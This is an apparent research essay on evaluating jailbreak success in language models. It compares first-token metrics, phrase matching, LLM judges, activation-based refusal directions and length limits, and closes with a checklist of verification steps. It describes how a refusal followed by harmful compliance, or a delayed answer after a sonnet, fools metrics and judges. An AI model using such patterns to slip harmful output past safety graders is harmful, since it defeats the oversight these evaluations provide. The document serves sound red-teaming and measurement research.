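When a model refuses and then complies, refusal takes the lead almost immediately, so a measure based on the timing of the first lead would classify the response as a failed jailbreak. The complete curve might show compliance regaining the lead when the persona begins with "Sure". Counting sign changes, which Park and colleagues also tried, would capture this shift, but also every other fluctuation.

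The method needs the logits of all the listed tokens at every step, but some commercial services return only the most likely tokens. When Park and colleagues kept only the top 20, just 2–3% of the refusal tokens were visible, and the scores barely correlated with the originals. A researcher who has to generate the whole response anyway will usually learn more about the outcome from the text than from the curve. The curve is more useful for studying when a model's tendency to refuse changes.

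### Phrases in the full text

Matching phrases takes almost no computation once the response exists. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) used phrase matching in *Defensive Refusal Bias* to count refusals in 2,390 conversations from a competition in which students defend computer networks. The requests were legitimate, and none were jailbreaks. Three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand to check the matcher, which agreed with their majority verdict 80.0% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.60, where 1 is perfect. The matcher counted 50.0% of the responses as refusals, while the researchers counted 35.0%.

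These percentages are enough to reconstruct all four counts:

| | Refusal according to people | Not a refusal according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal according to the matcher | 65 | 35 |
| Not a refusal according to the matcher | 5 | 95 |

About a third of the apparent refusals were therefore not refusals. A likely reason is that the patterns include "potentially dangerous" and "could be used for", which are also natural in helpful security advice.

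Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds, but the counts don't clearly support this. In the sample, the matcher flagged 35 of the 130 responses that weren't refusals, or 27%. It can't have flagged that share in the full data, where it flagged only 12.2% of all conversations, so the sample must contain a much larger share of apparent refusals. If the sample consists of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, as the even split suggests, the estimated true rate is 0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05, or 12.3%, and the false flags and missed refusals almost exactly cancel. Oversampling apparent refusals is a sensible way to find errors, but researchers have to weight the results before applying them to the full data.

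For jailbreaks, phrase matching distinguishes "I cannot" from "I can help" and from the Roman numeral I. It still fails when a model refuses and then complies, because the refusal phrase is in the text. Matching only at the start of the response doesn't solve this. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, tested such a matcher on responses from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals. Of the responses that gave substantive help with the harmful request, it wrongly counted 11.8% as failed jailbreaks, which can only happen when a response opens with a listed refusal phrase. The test used categories chosen because they are easy to misclassify, so this figure doesn't estimate how common such responses are.

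A word list learned from data still requires new labels. Park and colleagues selected the words that best separated successful jailbreaks from other responses. Their list had an AUROC of about 0.93 on the kinds of responses that supplied the words, but averaged only about 0.65 on other attacks or models. Many of the words came from particular harmful topics and were weak indicators of compliance in general.

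### Judges of the full response

Two of the most widely used judges date from 2024. HarmBench includes a classifier trained to decide whether a response carries out a particular harmful behaviour. StrongREJECT provides a scoring guide written to identify "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model doesn't refuse but gives little useful content. Both judges read the response together with the request, so neither depends on a shared first token.

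*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier and three general chat models with human labels on 596 responses, about 45% of which people had labelled as harmful. In the table, precision is the share of apparent successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge finds. The last column follows from these figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
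|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same responses could therefore support a success rate of 3% or 53%. The chat models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so the results don't show how well a larger judge would do. The responses also come from the set HarmBench used to validate its classifier, so the comparison probably favours that classifier.

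Gao next tested how judges handle a refusal followed by compliance, by putting a single refusal sentence in front of harmful responses that each judge had correctly identified and leaving the harmful text unchanged. Judges given the whole response could still make the same error as a first-token metric. The verdict changed to harmless in 39% of cases for Phi-3.5-mini, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for Qwen2.5-3B (which had identified only 16 harmful responses to begin with), but in 0.4% for the HarmBench classifier. Even a human annotator made this mistake on two of 80 responses.

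The HarmBench classifier looks like the safest choice from this test, but other evidence is less favourable. When Kumar and Ahuja read replies by hand, they noticed that it had missed some successful jailbreaks. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes a larger check, in which people labelled 500 of the 4 million replies from a run that repeatedly altered harmful prompts until the model complied. HarmBench's precision was 79%, similar to Gao's figure. But of the harmful replies flagged by HarmBench or the other judge, Granite, HarmBench flagged only 30%. Granite flagged 85%, but only 14% of all the replies it flagged were harmful.

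Even the 30% is probably too generous, because it leaves out harmful replies that both judges missed. People checked 96 replies that both judges had passed and found 3 harmful ones. At that rate, the millions of replies that both judges passed would include more than 100,000 harmful ones, although three cases are too few for a firm estimate.

Different definitions of harmful content could explain part of the gap between 97% and 30% recall. *Escaping Alignment* counted partial and degraded harmful content, while HarmBench's instructions exclude minimal instances.

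A judge's accuracy also depends on the type of response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and the human labels confirmed only 1,437 as harmful. On a balanced selection, four other judges did little better than chance on average, and agreement between judges didn't reliably mean that they were right. These results describe difficult cases, because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to label.

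Judges can also do well. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a study of jailbreaks spoken in a mixture of languages, used GPT-4.1 to label responses as refused, deflected or jailbroken. In 360 comparisons with human labels, the judge and the person disagreed twice over whether a response was a refusal or a jailbreak, and 39 times over whether it was a deflection or a jailbreak. However, the labelling instructions define a jailbroken response as one that engages with the topic "without an explicit refusal". A refusal followed by harmful content doesn't fit that definition, so the low error rate is little evidence of how well the judge handles such responses.

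Davis and colleagues compared judges on several types of response from SORRY-Bench and averaged the results over three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Error ranges from 0, complete agreement with the human labels, to 1, complete disagreement.

| Type of response | Refusal phrase at the start | Plain yes-or-no judge | StrongREJECT scoring guide | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic refusal | 0.059 | 0.137 | 0.293 | 0.000 |
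| Refusal with a safe alternative | 0.000 | 0.088 | 0.302 | 0.011 |
| Incoherent | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.305 | 0.065 |
| Incomplete, but fulfils the request | 0.000 | 0.575 | 0.666 | 0.519 |
| Substantive help | 0.118 | 0.621 | 0.633 | 0.425 |

The last column is their own method. A model sees only the response and reconstructs the request that the response's content would answer, ignoring anything the response merely repeats or refuses. Another query produces five decoys, which are similar requests for something slightly different. For each decoy, the model decides whether the reconstruction, the decoy or neither asks for the same thing as the original request. The response counts as a success if the model chooses the reconstruction in most of these comparisons.

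This design suits refusals followed by compliance, because an opening refusal shouldn't affect the reconstruction. But it takes at least seven queries per response and misses many successes, because roughly 40% of the responses that fulfilled the request didn't contain enough information to reconstruct it. Davis and colleagues accept this because they consider false successes the more serious problem, but missed successes are just as serious in a study of delayed compliance.

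The choice of judge also has a large effect on published results. Using a plain yes-or-no judge, Davis and colleagues measured a success rate of 6% for one attack when the judge was Qwen and 88% when it was Gemma. They attribute the 82-point gap to the judge alone. However, they ran the attacks separately for each judge, and the judge gave feedback during attacks that needed it, so the responses may have differed too. Gao's comparison avoids this problem because all four judges labelled the same text.

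### Compliance beyond the length limit

Even a perfect judge can't label text that the generation limit cut off, and it may receive only part of what the model wrote. Gao passes only the first 512 tokens of each response to the judge.

Let q be the true attack success rate, and G(L) the share of successes in which the harmful content starts within the first L tokens. If the judge reads only those L tokens and raises no false alarms, the measured success rate is at most q G(L). For example, if an attack succeeds 40% of the time but only a quarter of its successes turn harmful within the limit, the measured rate is at most 10%. An attack that succeeds 20% of the time and produces harmful content immediately would appear twice as effective.

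With the Roman numeral prompt, a short token limit can cut off the response before the harmful answer starts. The prompt calls for a sonnet first, so at 14 lines and ten tokens a line, the harmful answer wouldn't start until after about 140 tokens. A limit of 128 tokens would leave only an unfinished poem, while 512 tokens would probably include the harmful answer. A limit just past 140 tokens might not be enough, because a judge that ignores minimal content might not count the first few words of the answer.

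A short limit can also produce the opposite error, if a reply starts with an offer of help and refuses later. To find the replies that could contain either error, the researcher can record whether each one ended with an end token or reached the limit. Replies that ended with an end token are complete, so only the others need extending. If 50 of 1,000 replies reach a 512-token limit, extending those to 2,048 tokens takes at most 76,800 more generation steps, compared with up to 1.5 million if all 1,000 needed extending. The judge's input limit has to be long enough for the extended replies.

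### Phrases first, then a judge

Using a judge only for unclear responses reduces the cost. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compares models' stated safety rules with their behaviour, and labels responses in two stages. A program first looks for 48 refusal phrases. It labels a response of under 30 characters as a refusal, and a substantive response with none of the phrases as compliance. If a refusal phrase appears with more than 200 characters of content, a judge reads the prompt and the response and labels the response as a refusal, compliance or partial compliance.

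Mittal designed the second stage partly for replies that refuse and then provide the information. It should catch most of them, since a useful harmful answer is usually longer than 200 characters. But no judge checks a long response that contains none of the listed phrases. Davis and colleagues give an example in which a model asked to advertise laundry detergent as food for children instead warns parents about the danger, without using a standard refusal phrase. Mittal's first stage would probably label this response as compliance.

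The counts from Campbell and colleagues give a rough idea of the benefit. If a perfect judge had checked all 100 responses that their matcher flagged, it would have corrected the 35 wrongly flagged as refusals. Only the 5 refusals among the unflagged responses would have remained as errors, reducing the error rate from 20% to 2.5%. With jailbreaks, the remaining error could be much larger because more of the unflagged responses may be incoherent or off topic. Judging a random sample of unflagged responses would show how large it is.

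In a small pilot, Mittal found more than 85% agreement between the phrase labels and a model's labels. The main study used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge. Mittal describes it as external to the models under evaluation, but it is one of the four models evaluated, so it judged some of its own responses.

### Activations before the reply

Siu and colleagues avoid token lists because they misclassify openings such as "I can do that!" and "Here's why I cannot help", and because building one requires knowing in advance how a model refuses. Their method, COSMIC, chooses a refusal direction by comparing activations.

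As in earlier work, COSMIC starts with candidate directions from every layer, taken at the last five positions before the reply. It then selects the 10% of layers in which harmful and harmless prompts differ most, and uses the activations there, at the first output position, to test each candidate. Let a be the average activation for harmless prompts and b the average for harmful ones. Let a₊ be the harmless average after adding the candidate direction, and b₋ the harmful average after removing it. The score is

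score = cos(a₊, b) + cos(a, b₋)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A good refusal direction should make harmless prompts look like harmful ones when added, and the reverse when removed.

For example, if a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 2), adding the candidate (0, 2) to a gives b, and removing b's component along the candidate gives a. Both similarities are 1, so the score is 2, the maximum. The candidate (1, 0) scores only 0.45. Adding it to a gives (2, 0), whose similarity to b is 0.45, and removing b's component along it leaves (0, 2), which is at right angles to a and so has similarity 0.

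COSMIC also rejects candidates that change the output distribution too much on harmless prompts. That check uses the model's output but no list of refusal tokens, so the method avoids the problem of ambiguous tokens when choosing a direction. It is less certain that the method finds refusal itself, because its scoring assumes that harmful prompts lead to refusals and harmless ones to answers. That assumption can fail with jailbreaks. Kumar and Ahuja cite an earlier study in which the model represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks but still didn't refuse.

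An internal signal before the reply also can't establish what the model later wrote. The activations at the first output position depend only on the prompt, so they are identical for two sampled replies to the same prompt, even if one is a refusal and the other is harmful. With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the reply, so a predictor could in principle be accurate, as the hidden states of reasoning models suggest. But someone has to label complete replies to train or test that predictor. In the two-persona case, a strong refusal signal could even be correct, because the model refuses before it complies.

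Park and colleagues measured activations along a refusal direction and used them to predict whether a jailbreak had succeeded. Averaged over four models, the AUROC was 0.725 with only the first generation step and 0.826 with the whole response, which suggests that the later activations add information. A researcher who has activations for the whole response also has its text.

### Checking a first-token filter

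A first-token metric can still be useful as a quick filter when an experiment has too many prompts or interventions for full responses. The following checks keep its errors visible:

1. Start with jailbreak prompts whose full replies a judge has labelled as successful. Run the metric on them before changing the model. The share that it counts as refusals is the do-nothing baseline, and it belongs next to every refusal rate in the results.

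2. Report the baseline and the results separately for each jailbreak method. If the baseline is high for one method, use full responses for that method.

3. For each method, draw a random sample of full responses that the metric counts as refusals, and another of those it doesn't. Ask two questions about every response: does the model decline, and does it provide the requested harmful content? Weight the two samples by the sizes of the groups they represent before estimating a rate.

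4. Record which replies reached the length limit and extend them, or report them as unresolved.

5. Check the judge against human labels, including some for refusals followed by compliance. Gao's test with an added refusal sentence is a simple way to see whether the judge relies too much on the opening.

6. Repeat the checks after an intervention or defence, because it may have changed how replies begin.

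The labels for the third step should cover more than refusal and harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) has people sort responses into refusals, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance and incoherent text. Its human check showed that the judge had labelled many refusals as compliance. Picking only one of these four classes can't capture a response that both refuses and complies, so asking the two separate questions is better, with an extra label for incoherent text.

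The samples can be small if the aim is only to find methods for which the metric fails badly. If 38% of a method's apparent refusals contain harmful content, a random sample of ten has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 5%, a 95% chance takes 59 responses. For the 35 attack styles that Kumar and Ahuja use, 20 responses per style with up to 512 tokens each would take at most 358,400 generation steps. Their check of 28,000 changes could have required 14 million steps with full responses, about 40 times as many.
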